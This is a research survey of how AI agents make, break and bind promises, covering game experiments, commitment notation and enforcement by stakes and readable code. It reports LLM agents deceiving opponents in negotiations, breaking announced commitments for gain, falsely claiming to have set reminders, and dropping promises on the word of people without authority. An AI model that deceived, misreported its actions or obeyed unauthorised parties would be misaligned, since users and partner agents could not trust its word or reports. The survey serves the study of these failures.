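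The instructions do not fully explain the results, since models given the same instructions behaved differently. In the common-pool game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke between 42% and 49% of its announcements, and Qwen3-30B broke none. Qwen3-30B may have kept its word because it was less able to find the better action, not because it was more faithful. In about 80% of cases in the project game, it stuck to its announcement even though changing its action would have raised its own payoff without hurting the group.

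Assigning the announcements gave all nine models the same opportunities, which makes the comparison between them fair. Shi and colleagues add that a model that departs from an assigned commitment would probably depart from its own as well. Vanberg's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because his participants kept their own promises and ignored those of others. Another reason for doubt is that a model that plans to contribute nothing might say so if it could choose its announcement, and it would then break no promise. Another model with the same plan might announce five tokens to encourage the others, which would be deceptive. An experiment with assigned announcements cannot distinguish between these two models.

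### Did the models know that they were breaking their word?

Shi and colleagues also examined the models' short explanations of their choices. They used another model, GPT-5.1, to score 20,428 explanations of breaches on a scale from 1 (no mention of the announcement) to 5 (strategic reasoning about it). They conclude that in most breaches the models did not express awareness that they were breaking a promise, and that this looks more like pursuing payoffs without reflection than deliberate deception.

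The scores support a weaker claim. In 54% of the breaches, the explanation either left out the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging a departure from it. Another 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering", and 16% were explicit or strategic. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano account for much of the 54%, with no acknowledgement in 85% and 89% of their breaches, respectively. Without these two models, the overall share falls to 42%, and it was below half in five of the nine models.

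A written explanation is also weak evidence of why a model acted. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took five fish after an announcement of zero and explained, "I publicly announced 0 to encourage others to catch more". This explanation earned the highest score for awareness, but the researchers had written the announcement, so the model was giving a motive for an announcement it never made. Qwen3-30B argued that taking more than zero would violate its promise and concluded that zero was best, but its recorded choice was five. Some companies also filter their models' reasoning before outsiders can read it. A model that doesn't mention its promise may have overlooked it or considered it without writing that down.

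### Deals that agents choose for themselves

O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, let agents make their own promises and deal with the consequences over many turns. In their simplified version of the board game Risk, four players fight over a map, and each has a secret objective to conquer two of its regions. Once per turn, a player may open private talks with an opponent, for example to agree on a truce or ask for troops. Nothing enforces these deals, but a betrayed player can retaliate later. This threat disappears at the end, because the first player to reach its objective wins immediately. In one game the paper describes, Yellow betrayed Blue on turn 17 and won.

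In each of 82 games, one person played against three AI agents drawn from a pool of six models. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with AI agents alone. The people kept 65.4% of their agreements and the mixed group of AI agents kept 70.2%. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.43), although O'Neill and colleagues describe the human players as significantly less reliable in their abstract. The difference was statistically significant only when people were compared with the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%.

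Using the agents' private reasoning to identify deception, O'Neill and colleagues also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the mixed group. An agent can respect a truce while lying about which regions it wants, so a high rate of kept agreements gives a receiver little assurance that the agent's other statements are true.

When O'Neill and colleagues prompted the agents to deceive when necessary, the share of negotiations with a deceptive message rose from 21.1% to 83.0%. The share of agreements kept fell much less, from 70.6% to 62.2%. The agents also won more often, in 32.7% of games instead of 22.2%, so the risk of retaliation did not outweigh the benefits of deception against these opponents. It is unclear how much of the gain came from breaking agreements and how much from better lies.

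In another variant, the researchers told the agents to deal with a single partner, and the share of agreements kept rose to 77.0%. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that repeated dealings with the same partner make agents more reliable. The share could also have risen because an agent with one partner has fewer conflicting deals.

A truce with a neighbour that the agent had no wish to attack counts as a kept agreement, just like one that the agent gave up a victory to keep. The 70% therefore does not measure how often promises were kept when breaking them would have been advantageous. Shi and colleagues could calculate exactly how much a model would gain by breaking a promise, but the models had not made those promises.

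### Promises that the agent cannot keep

An agent may also fail to keep a promise because it was never able to. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or in the way it runs can carry it out. They distinguish three reasons:

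- The agent lacks the capability. It promises to email a summary but has no email tool, or to remember a preference but keeps no memory between sessions.
- The agent will not be running at the right time and cannot schedule anything.
- Someone else would have to act, and the agent cannot delegate the task to them, as in "A colleague will call you back".

The coordinator's implied promise in the database case was of this last kind, since it could not make the other agent join.

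Tang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, 293 requests that invite a promise, such as requests for a reminder or a call from staff. The models had no tools and were not told what happens after a reply ends. They failed in 45.9% of their replies. Most of these failures were empty promises, but 8.7% of all replies made a false report rather than a promise, claiming that the model had already done something, as in "Done! I've set a reminder".

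The 45.9% figure probably overstates how often the models fail in ordinary use. The automated checker sometimes flagged replies that human reviewers accepted, though Tang and colleagues calculate that the rate would be at least 31.5% even if the checker was wrong in every such case. They also wrote about half of the requests from templates. On requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, the models failed in 26.2% of replies.

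The models had nothing to gain from a false promise, so these failures need not reflect bad faith. Tang and colleagues attribute them to models' mistaken assumptions about their own situation. To test this, they added facts about that situation to the prompt, such as "You cannot act between messages or after this conversation ends." The share of replies that failed fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, so missing information explains a good part of the problem, but not all of it.

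The researchers then gave the models a scheduling tool, which made many of the promises possible to keep. In 7.6% of the cases where keeping a promise required the tool, the model made the promise but did not use the tool, excluding replies that mainly asked for details such as the time of the reminder. The same added sentences did not help here. The model could have kept its word but failed to arrange it, which in a person would look more like carelessness than deceit.

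GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies when it had no tools, and it never falsely claimed to have done something. It usually said it could not help or told the user how to get the result another way. It also judged all the replies, including its own, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

An empty promise and a broken one have the same result for the person waiting for a reminder. But an operator can detect an empty promise as the agent makes it, by comparing the reply with a list of the agent's tools. To detect bad faith, an investigator usually has to wait for the breach and then work out what the sender intended. When Tang and colleagues had a program compare replies with the tool list and made the model rewrite those it flagged, the failure rate without tools fell by 42.5 percentage points. A penalty cannot make a model without a scheduler send a reminder,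 though it might give the operator a reason to install one.

### What a receiver may infer

A receiver should therefore check first whether the sender can do what it promises, and then whether it would gain by doing so. A model that maximizes its payoff regardless of what it announced will break a promise to pay into a common pool. In the joint-task game, the same model will keep a promise to join if it is confident enough that the other agent will join too. So the 56.6% rate of broken announcements is a poor guide to how often senders break promises they have their own reasons to keep.

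When a sender would gain by breaking its word, the value of a promise depends on whether senders who will keep it make it more often than those who will not. In the Santa Barbara experiment, when senders could write messages, 73% of those who cooperated had promised to, compared with 26% of those who did not cooperate. The odds of cooperation were therefore about 2.8 times as high for senders who promised as for senders overall, and the probability was 79% rather than 57%.

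Neither experiment with language models in games provides the numbers for a similar calculation, so a receiver can't get a good estimate from them of how much a promise by one of these models should change the receiver's expectations. Shi and colleagues assigned announcements regardless of what the model was going to do, so they could not carry information about its plans. O'Neill and colleagues counted the deals that agents kept, but not how often they would have done the same thing without a deal.

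A receiver can run the same model many times to see what it does, which isn't possible with a person. This works better for some models than for others. In the games of Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer all five times in 92.7% of cases, but Qwen3-30B did so in only 22.2%. A bigger difficulty is that the receiver seldom knows what the sender's principal has told the sender to do. O'Neill and colleagues roughly quadrupled the rate of deception by changing only the models' instructions. A company that tests a model under its own prompt may therefore learn little about how the same model will treat it under another company's prompt.

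## What exactly has a sender committed to, and who can release it?

The coordinator in the database case broke its word only if its message was a promise rather than a report. Designers of languages for software agents first tried to settle such questions by referring to the sender's beliefs and intentions, and later by referring to obligations that outsiders can check.

### From private beliefs to public obligations

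Two early languages, KQML and the standard of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), defined a message by the sender's state of mind. The FIPA standard had 22 message types with formal preconditions, according to *The Civilization Framework* (Liu, 2026). Arcol, the language that most influenced the FIPA standard, allowed an agent to inform another of something only if it believed the statement and could establish that the other did not. An agent that repeated an agreed price to close a negotiation would break this rule, because it would know that the other agent already believed the statement.

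A more serious difficulty is that nobody else can tell whether the sender followed the rules. Singh (1999), in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, objects that there is no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of agents built differently by different people. One program may keep a list of statements labelled "beliefs", another may have no such list, and a third may have one that doesn't affect its actions. Liu sums up the criticism by saying that rules cannot serve as a standard if nobody can test compliance with them. LLM agents often write out their reasoning, but the explanations that Shi and colleagues collected show how weak this evidence of beliefs and intentions can be.

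In *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*, Fornara and Colombetti (2002) accept that defining messages by agents' beliefs may work when the agents cooperate. But when agents from different vendors compete, none can safely assume much about how the others reason. Like Singh, Fornara and Colombetti define each message by the social commitments it creates.

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, recalls that in older AI research a commitment belonged to a single agent that stuck to a belief or a course of action. A social commitment is something one agent owes another, the creditor. Cristiano Castelfranchi's influential 1995 account requires that the creditor want the result and that both sides know this. Singh considers this too demanding and gives the example of mailing a letter that offers a student a research post. He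 is committed as soon as he mails it, although the student doesn't know about it yet. If the letter gets lost, he can escape the commitment, but only because nobody else is aware of it. Anyone who found the letter could prove that he had made the offer.

This approach also applies to reports, because Singh treats an assertion as committing the speaker to the statement. If a sender reports that a shipment has left when it hasn't, the sender has breached a commitment, even if it made an honest mistake. An outsider can establish the breach without knowing what the sender believed.

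### The life cycle of a commitment

Researchers write a social commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) defines this as the debtor committing to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition comes to hold. For example, C(buyer, seller, seller delivers the socks, buyer pays $5) commits the buyer to pay once the seller has delivered. Singh's 1999 ontology also includes the group in which the agents interact, such as a marketplace or a company. The group's rules apply to the commitment, and the group settles disputes.

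The table shows what can happen to a commitment. All the operations come from that ontology except detach, which Singh includes in his later lecture slides.

| Operation | What happens | Who brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The commitment comes into existence | Usually the debtor, by making a promise |
| Detach | The condition comes true, so the debtor now owes the result outright | Whoever fulfils the condition, often the creditor |
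| Discharge | The result comes about | Usually the debtor |
| Cancel | The debtor withdraws | The debtor, within the group's rules |
| Release | The debtor no longer owes anything, without having succeeded or failed | The creditor or the group |
| Delegate | Another agent becomes the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Another agent becomes the creditor | The present creditor, if authorized, or the group |

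The effect of cancelling a commitment depends on when the debtor cancels. Under the commitment life cycle in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a buyer that cancels before the seller delivers merely terminates the commitment, but a buyer that cancels after delivery violates it. If the seller fails to deliver, the commitment expires and the buyer owes nothing.

Fornara and Colombetti use "cancel" differently from Singh. They allow only the creditor to cancel, which Singh would call a release, and they give the debtor no way to withdraw once it has accepted. An agent built on Singh's terms could therefore send "cancel" and treat its commitment as ended, while an agent built on Fornara and Colombetti's terms would treat that commitment as still binding.

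### From an instruction to a breach

An instruction alone usually does not oblige the receiver. Fornara and Colombetti argue that one agent cannot directly commit another unless it has authority over that agent. Without that authority, its request creates only a precommitment, which the receiver can accept, reject or allow to lapse.

Suppose the coordinator in the database case had worded its messages more precisely. Call the two agents A and B. The log might then look like this:

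| Time | Logged event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The coordinator asks A to start the merge by 12:00 | A can accept, but owes nothing yet |
| 10:01 | The coordinator promises A that B will start by 12:05 if A starts by 12:00 | Creates C(coordinator, A, A starts by 12:00, B starts by 12:05) |
| 10:02 | A accepts the request | A now owes the coordinator a start by 12:00 |
| 10:10 | B agrees to take over the coordinator's promise to A | B replaces the coordinator as debtor |
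| 11:58 | A starts the merge | A has kept its word, and B now owes A a start by 12:05 |
| 12:05 | The deadline passes and B has not started | B is in breach |

To prove the breach, A has to show that the promise was made at 10:01, that B accepted it at 10:10, that A itself started at 11:58 and that B did not start at 12:05. A log can show that B did not start only if it would have recorded any start, so the cluster's own records are better evidence here than the messages between the agents. A also needs signatures, or a log that the parties trust, to show that each message came from the agent it names.

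Designers can write such conditions into a protocol in advance. *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives the example of a buyer's commitment to pay a seller, which the buyer creates by accepting an offer. The seller detaches the commitment by delivering within three time units of the acceptance, and the buyer discharges it by paying within three time units of the delivery. Each acceptance creates a separate commitment, so a buyer with two open orders cannot count one payment toward both.

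Under Singh's definition of delegation, A now has a claim against B and none against the coordinator. The definition does not require A's consent, although the group's rules might. Without such a rule, the coordinator could pass its promise to an agent with no assets and nothing else to lose. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different form of delegation, in which the delegator opens a new commitment record with the agent that takes on the work and links that record to the commitments it supports. The coordinator would still be committed to A that B will start, and B would be committed to the coordinator to start. After the breach, A would have a claim against the coordinator, and the coordinator would have one against B. This suits A better, because A can rely on the coordinator without knowing anything about B.

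If the entry at 10:10 were missing, B would have no obligation to anyone and the coordinator would be in breach. Promise theory, another approach that Liu describes, avoids this by letting agents promise only their own behaviour. The coordinator could promise to ask B and to tell A by 11:00 whether B has accepted, but it could not promise that B will start. A would then have an hour to change its plans.

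### Paying to withdraw

A debtor's circumstances can change after it makes a promise. In an earlier version of his ontology, Singh gave each commitment a clause stating when the debtor may cancel it. A clause that is always false makes the commitment irrevocable, and one that is always true lets the debtor cancel at any time. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a middle course, the levelled commitment contract, in which a party may withdraw by paying a penalty agreed in advance, and a higher penalty makes the commitment stronger.

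Suppose an agent agrees to clean a client's database, which will bring the agent a profit of 4 and the client a profit of 5. There is a 25% chance that, before the agent starts, someone else will offer it a job with a profit of 14. It can do only one of the jobs. If it withdraws from the first, the client receives only the withdrawal penalty.

| Contract | Agent's average profit | Client's average profit |
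|---|---|---|
| No withdrawal | 4 | 5 |
| Withdrawal for a penalty of 7 | 4.75 | 5.5 |
| Withdrawal without a penalty | 6.5 | 3.75 |

With a penalty of 7, the agent keeps 7 from the better job instead of earning 4 from the original one, and the client receives 7 instead of 5. Any penalty between 5 and 10 makes both better off than a rigid contract. Below 5, the client loses when the agent withdraws, and above 10, the agent never withdraws. The penalty also discourages wasteful withdrawals. An agent that could leave for free would do so for a job worth 5, gaining only 1, and the client would lose 5.

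Under a rigid contract, the agent could offer the client money for a release. But the two would have to negotiate quickly, and a client that knew about the other job could demand nearly all of the gain. They could agree in advance that the agent may leave if it gets an offer above a certain amount, but the client might have no way to check whether the agent had received one. With a fixed penalty, the agent can pay and leave without negotiating or proving that it has a better offer.

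If the client might also find a better deal, penalties can give each side a reason to wait for the other to withdraw first and pay. Both sides may then go through with a contract that neither still wants. Penalties also work only if someone can collect them, which is far from certain with AI agents.

### Who can release an LLM agent?

Singh gives only the creditor or the group the power to release a commitment. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLM agents follow a similar rule when they work for a team. They call the right to release a promise "standing". The person who received the promise has standing, as does anyone authorized by that person or by the operator's policy. Seniority alone does not give someone standing.

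They wrote 1,440 episodes set in company chat channels. In each, a team member asks the assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. The assistant then makes a promise, which the researchers wrote in advance to keep it the same for every model. In most episodes, someone later tries to cancel the request: the requester, a colleague whom the requester has put in charge, another colleague, the requester's manager or a bot. Some cancel directly, while others drop a hint, pass on what the requester supposedly said or claim that the task is impossible. The condition comes true after a short or a long delay. In half the episodes, the assistant's prompt includes a policy on who may cancel.

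The researchers used a quarter of the episodes to tune their prompts and the other 1,080 to compare six models. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model did the right thing. "Colleague" means a colleague without standing.

| Model | Kept promise: nobody cancelled, no policy | Kept promise: colleague cancelled directly, no policy | Kept promise: colleague cancelled directly, policy | Dropped promise: requester cancelled directly, no policy | Dropped promise: requester cancelled directly, policy |
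|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92 | 75 | 83 | 31 | 25 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 92 | 56 | 94 | 61 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 33 | 25 | 61 | 75 |
| gpt-6-luna | 64 | 33 | 72 | 92 | 61 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 69 | 11 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 83 | 17 | 83 | 100 | 100 |

Without a policy, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89% of runs and gpt-6.1-sol in 83% after a colleague without standing directly cancelled it. These figures somewhat overstate the colleague's influence, because the two models also failed to act in 31% and 17% of runs when nobody had cancelled. All of gpt-6.1-sol's failures without a cancellation came from a task in which the requester asked for an announcement but didn't supply the text, and the model sensibly asked for it. With the policy, both models kept their promises as often after a colleague's cancellation as when nobody had cancelled.

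Qwen3.5-9B tended to make the opposite mistake. It would reply to the requester, "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday," and then book the room when the agenda was final. The policy did not help, because the model had accepted the cancellation and then lost track of it. In another set of runs, the requester cancelled and a colleague then told the assistant to go ahead. Without a policy, five of the six models obeyed the colleague in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

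Wei and colleagues think that larger models are better at keeping track of a promise but defer to whoever speaks. Their comparison within one model family doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two Qwen models also differ in version and numerical precision. They found some further support when they let Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma reason before acting. Both models then carried out far fewer cancelled promises, but without a policy they also dropped more promises on the word of people with no standing to cancel them.

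The researchers then gave the models a record of the open promise and the person to whom they owed it. Qwen3.8-27B's rate of dropping promises without authorization fell from 64% to 10%, but Gemma's rate of carrying out cancelled promises rose from 53% to 74%. The record still listed the promise as open after the requester had cancelled it. When the researchers added the release to the record, Gemma's rate fell to 32%. A record that names only the debtor and the creditor can therefore mislead an agent about whether it still owes anything.

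Models that kept their own ledger of promises also made mistakes. With a ledger, Gemma carried out cancelled promises in only 4% of runs. But without a policy, the five models tested with a ledger wrongly recorded a promise as released in 42% to 85% of runs where someone without standing to release it spoke. Adding a ledger to the policy raised gpt-6-luna's overall accuracy from 49% to 83%. The other four models gained 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

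When there was no policy, Wei and colleagues did not score what the models did after a manager cancelled directly or gave a hint, because they saw no single right answer. A manager might be speaking for the company, and on Singh's account the group can also release a promise. An operator has to decide whether a manager can release the promise before the agent can respond correctly.

### Promises that do not fit the notation

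The promises in that experiment were clear, but ordinary language often is not. Fornara and Colombetti require each commitment to specify a period and whether the statement must be true throughout it or at some point within it. "The cluster will be free on Friday" could mean either. "I will join" has no deadline, so the sender can never definitely break it. "I'll try to get the other agent to join" commits the coordinator to an effort, which may not appear in a log. Someone has to translate such messages into the notation before it can be applied, and the sender and the receiver may translate them differently.

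The notation also assumes that someone can find out whether the condition and the result have come true. Fornara and Colombetti assign this job to a "notifier" without explaining how it would know. A sender can get around the problem by promising something easier to observe, as with Schelling's bought vote. Singh distinguishes a commitment to make the sky green from a commitment to make it appear green to the creditor. Similarly, B could promise that the merged database will pass A's tests rather than that it will contain no errors. A can verify that the database passes, but B can keep this promise and still leave errors that the tests miss.

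Even when each event is observable, agents may learn about it at different times. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, study how this leads agents to disagree about their commitments. Suppose A starts at 11:58 but its notice reaches B at 12:07. At 12:05, A believes that B owes it a start, while B believes that A missed the deadline and that B owes nothing. Chopra and Singh propose message patterns that keep both agents' records in agreement, provided the agents follow them.

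An agent may also have made two valid promises but be able to keep only one. The life cycle does not specify which one to break. Singh suggests that a model might need to represent the strength of a commitment in such cases, but his 1999 ontology does not include strength.

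## How can a sender bind itself in advance?

A record of commitments shows what each agent has promised, but gives no agent a reason to follow through. If B gains by leaving A stranded and expects no penalty, it will do so even though the log will show the breach. To make A believe its message, a sender has to change its own situation before A decides. Schelling's essay on bargaining gives the classic account of how to do this. In his analysis, a threat or promise is credible if carrying it out will be the sender's best choice when the time comes, or if the sender has given up the alternative.

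### Why an unbound threat fails

In the earlier game, two agents want the same block of computing time. Each gets 6 if both give way and 0 if both claim it. If only one claims it, that agent gets 7 and the other gets 2. Now suppose A chooses first and B sees A's choice before making its own. Before A chooses, B warns, "If you claim the block, I'll claim it too."

A can work out what this warning is worth by backward induction, reasoning from the last decision back to the first.

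1. If A claims, B gets 2 by giving way and 0 by claiming, so B will give way.
2. If A gives way, B gets 7 by claiming and 6 by giving way, so B will claim.
3. A therefore expects 7 from claiming and 2 from giving way, and it claims.

The warning doesn't affect this calculation because it changes none of the payoffs. But if B had made itself unable to give way, A would get 0 by claiming and 2 by giving way, so A would give way. B would then get 7 without a crash. Schelling notes that the more certain a sender is to carry out a threat, the less likely it is to have to carry it out.

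A promise fails when the other party can see that the sender will have no reason to keep it. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but the kidnapper knows that once the prisoner is free, he will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling suggests that the prisoner might confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or even commit one in front of the kidnapper. The prisoner would then have something to lose by talking, so the kidnapper could let him go.

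### Giving up an option

The most direct way for a sender to bind itself is to remove the alternative. If one driver speeds up so much that he can no longer stop, another driver who realizes this has to yield. Schelling also gives gentler examples. If a police officer writes the car's licence number on a numbered ticket before speaking to the driver, the driver can no longer talk him out of it and has no reason to threaten him. A time lock on a bank vault protects the staff in the same way.

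A principal can also bind an agent through its instructions. In one of Schelling's examples, a board authorizes its agent to pay at most $16,000 for a house and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this can only accept or refuse the offer. The principal of a software agent could get the same effect with a payment account that rejects anything above a limit. This works only if the seller can see the limit and the principal cannot raise it during the negotiation. If the limit exists only in an LLM agent's prompt, the seller usually cannot see it and the principal can usually raise it before the negotiation ends.

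In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study what they call disarmament, in which players commit in advance not to take certain actions. They focus on commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what the players did. Such a check binds a player only if the player loses something by breaking the commitment.

### Putting up a stake

A sender can therefore keep the option to back out but attach a penalty to it. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. A seller who knows about the bet can get no more than $16,000. The bet works because it exceeds $4,000, the most the buyer could gain by going above his limit.

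Suppose the sender in the joint-task game forfeits a stake *s* if it announces "I will join" and then stays out. A lie can raise its payoff by at most 1, from 7 to 8. If *s* is more than 1, a sender that plans to stay out does better by saying nothing, because silence gets it at least 7 and the lie gets it less than 7 even if the receiver believes it. Only a sender that plans to join will then make the announcement, which removes Aumann's objection that both kinds of sender would say the same thing.

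The sender might still change its mind if it begins to doubt that the receiver will join. If *p* is the probability that the receiver joins, the sender's expected payoff is 9*p* from joining and 7 + *p* − *s* from staying out. The sender should therefore join if *p* is at least (7 − *s*)/8.

| Stake | Probability that the receiver joins, above which the sender should join |
|---|---|
| 0 | 87.5% |
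| 1.5 | 69% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% |
| More than 7 | Any |

With a stake of more than 7, joining is the sender's best choice whatever the receiver does. The receiver then gets 9 by joining and 8 by staying out, so it joins without having to stake anything. With a smaller stake, the receiver has to work out why the sender would risk the money, and the sender has to trust the receiver to work this out.

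A large stake is also risky for the sender. A sender that has staked more than 7 will join even if the receiver never got the message, and it will then get 0. If both agents would otherwise stay out and get 7, the sender should stake that much only if it thinks the receiver is at least 7/9 (about 78%) likely to join.

### Who holds the money, and who gets it

Schelling points out a weakness in the buyer's bet. The third party collects nothing if the buyer sticks to $16,000, so the seller can offer it a modest sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 if it refuses. The buyer can guard against this by betting with more people than the seller can afford to approach, or with someone whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

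A program can hold the money instead. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) describes an agent that hires another to carry out a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. Neither agent has to trust the other, though both have to trust the contract's code and the blockchain that runs it. Xu proposes this design but has not tested it. It suits computations, which can come with a proof, better than tasks such as the database merge. A deposit also binds an agent that could return under a new name, because the agent has already paid.

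The forfeited money can go to the receiver, which then loses less from a breach. In the joint-task game, a stake of between 7 and 9 that goes to the stranded agent makes joining the best choice for both agents, whatever the other does. A stake above 9 would be a mistake, because the receiver would get more from a breach than from the merge and would have a reason to prevent the sender from starting.

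Agents with nothing to deposit can divide the exchange into small steps. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does, but each is tempted to cheat if the other pays first. If they alternate small contributions, neither ever risks more than one instalment. The incentive to cheat remains, since whoever pays last can skip the last instalment, and the other can foresee that by backward induction. Schelling recommends the same approach for threats that are too drastic to be believable. A donor country is unlikely to end all its aid over one misuse of funds, but it can credibly cut the aid a little each time.

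### Contracts between learning agents

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) brought enforceable contracts from economics into multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn by trial and error to maximize their own rewards. One agent proposes a contract that transfers reward between the agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. Agents under a contract can still choose any action. The paper's simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which a defector must transfer 1.5 units of reward to a cooperator. The table gives the payoff to the agent whose choice is on the left.

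| | No contract: other cooperates | No contract: other defects | Contract: other cooperates | Contract: other defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | 0 | −2 | −1.5 | −2 |

Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up with −2. With it, each does better by cooperating, and both get −1. Any fine above 1 would have this effect. Both agents have a reason to sign because they can predict how each will behave with and without the contract.

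Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for games in which every agent can see the full state. They assume that one agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal and that contracts can penalize any deviation. Every equilibrium that survives backward induction then yields the highest possible total reward. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than having none. The proposer keeps any reward beyond that, so it proposes the contract that maximizes the total reward.

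The same argument shows that only the proposer gains. Christoffersen and colleagues say this may not matter for a fleet of robots but is clearly unfair in other settings. Letting several agents make proposals would not solve the problem, because the agents could then end up with less than the highest total. Capping the transfers would make the result fairer but might reduce the total.

Contracts were tested in five simulated games with two, four or eight agents. In one, called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave it to others. A contract lets agents pay each other for each piece of waste removed. For comparison, some agents could give each other reward whenever they liked but could not commit to doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total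 reward, whereas agents that could only give gifts did much worse. Gifts could generally be as large as contract payments, so this is good evidence that commitment made the difference.

In the harder games, ordinary training often failed, probably because a proposer cannot judge a contract until the others have learned how to respond to it. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts, then let the proposer choose. In Cleanup and the other two complex games, these agents almost always matched or beat a single controller trained to maximize total reward. The exception was a game with so much space that two agents hardly got in each other's way.

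No agent in these experiments could break a contract, because the simulation changed the rewards directly. The researchers also wrote the terms and left the agents only one number to choose, such as the price for removing a piece of waste. The results show that selfish agents can learn to use perfectly enforced contracts.

### Handing the decision to code that others can read

A sender can also hand its decision to a program that the receiver can read. van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing this idea in 1988 and Moshe Tennenholtz with formalizing it further in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

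In the prisoner's dilemma, Tennenholtz has both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. The program only compares two texts, so it avoids an endless loop in which each program tries to predict the other. Two copies cooperate, and each player gets −1. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets −2 at best. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and nobody fines a defector. This works only if the program each player reads is the one that makes the decision, so someone has to prevent the players from swapping programs afterwards.

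Commitments that depend on the other side's commitments are not new. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match their competitors' prices. A seller then wins no customers by cutting its price, so all of them do best to charge the monopoly price. The arrangement is very good for the sellers but bad for their customers, who are not party to it.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a general result that Tennenholtz reached for programs and Kalai and colleagues reached in 2010 for conditional commitments. An equilibrium can produce any feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee itself −2 by defecting. An equilibrium can therefore give both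 players −1, but another can give the first player −0.5 on average and the second −2. The programs would produce these unequal payoffs by having both players cooperate half of the time and only the second player cooperate the other half. Conditional commitments make good outcomes possible, but the players still have to agree on one of them.

Tennenholtz's program is also brittle. If two players write equivalent programs that differ by one comma, both programs will defect. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program would do against it. When two such programs play each other, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and the rest copy it. With a 5% chance of cooperating outright, this takes 20 steps on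 average. A program that always defects gets an average of −1.9 against Oesterheld's program, whereas one that cooperates gets −1. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer emphasize that programs of this kind respond identically to any two programs that behave the same way.

### Can language models use readable code?

Others can't read an LLM agent as they would a short program, but the agent can write such a program and use it to determine the agent's actions. Other agents then have to understand that program. Some theorists have designed programs that cooperate only if they can prove something about the other program, but such proofs are difficult in practice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) instead uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code.

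Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read such code. They took 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they had scrambled all the names. Newer models may do better. But a receiver has to predict how a program will treat the receiver's own program, which is harder. Models were also significantly less accurate on programs that make random choices, as Oesterheld's more robust program does.

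Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of Kimi K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Each agent wrote a new program ten times, each time after seeing its opponent's last program and the results. Some agents were told to maximize their payoffs, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents, and all three types generally did best against the cooperative agents.

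But these results provide little evidence about commitment through readable code. The programs inspected each other most in the first of the ten contests and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. That strategy relies on repeated play and works just as well when nobody can read the code.

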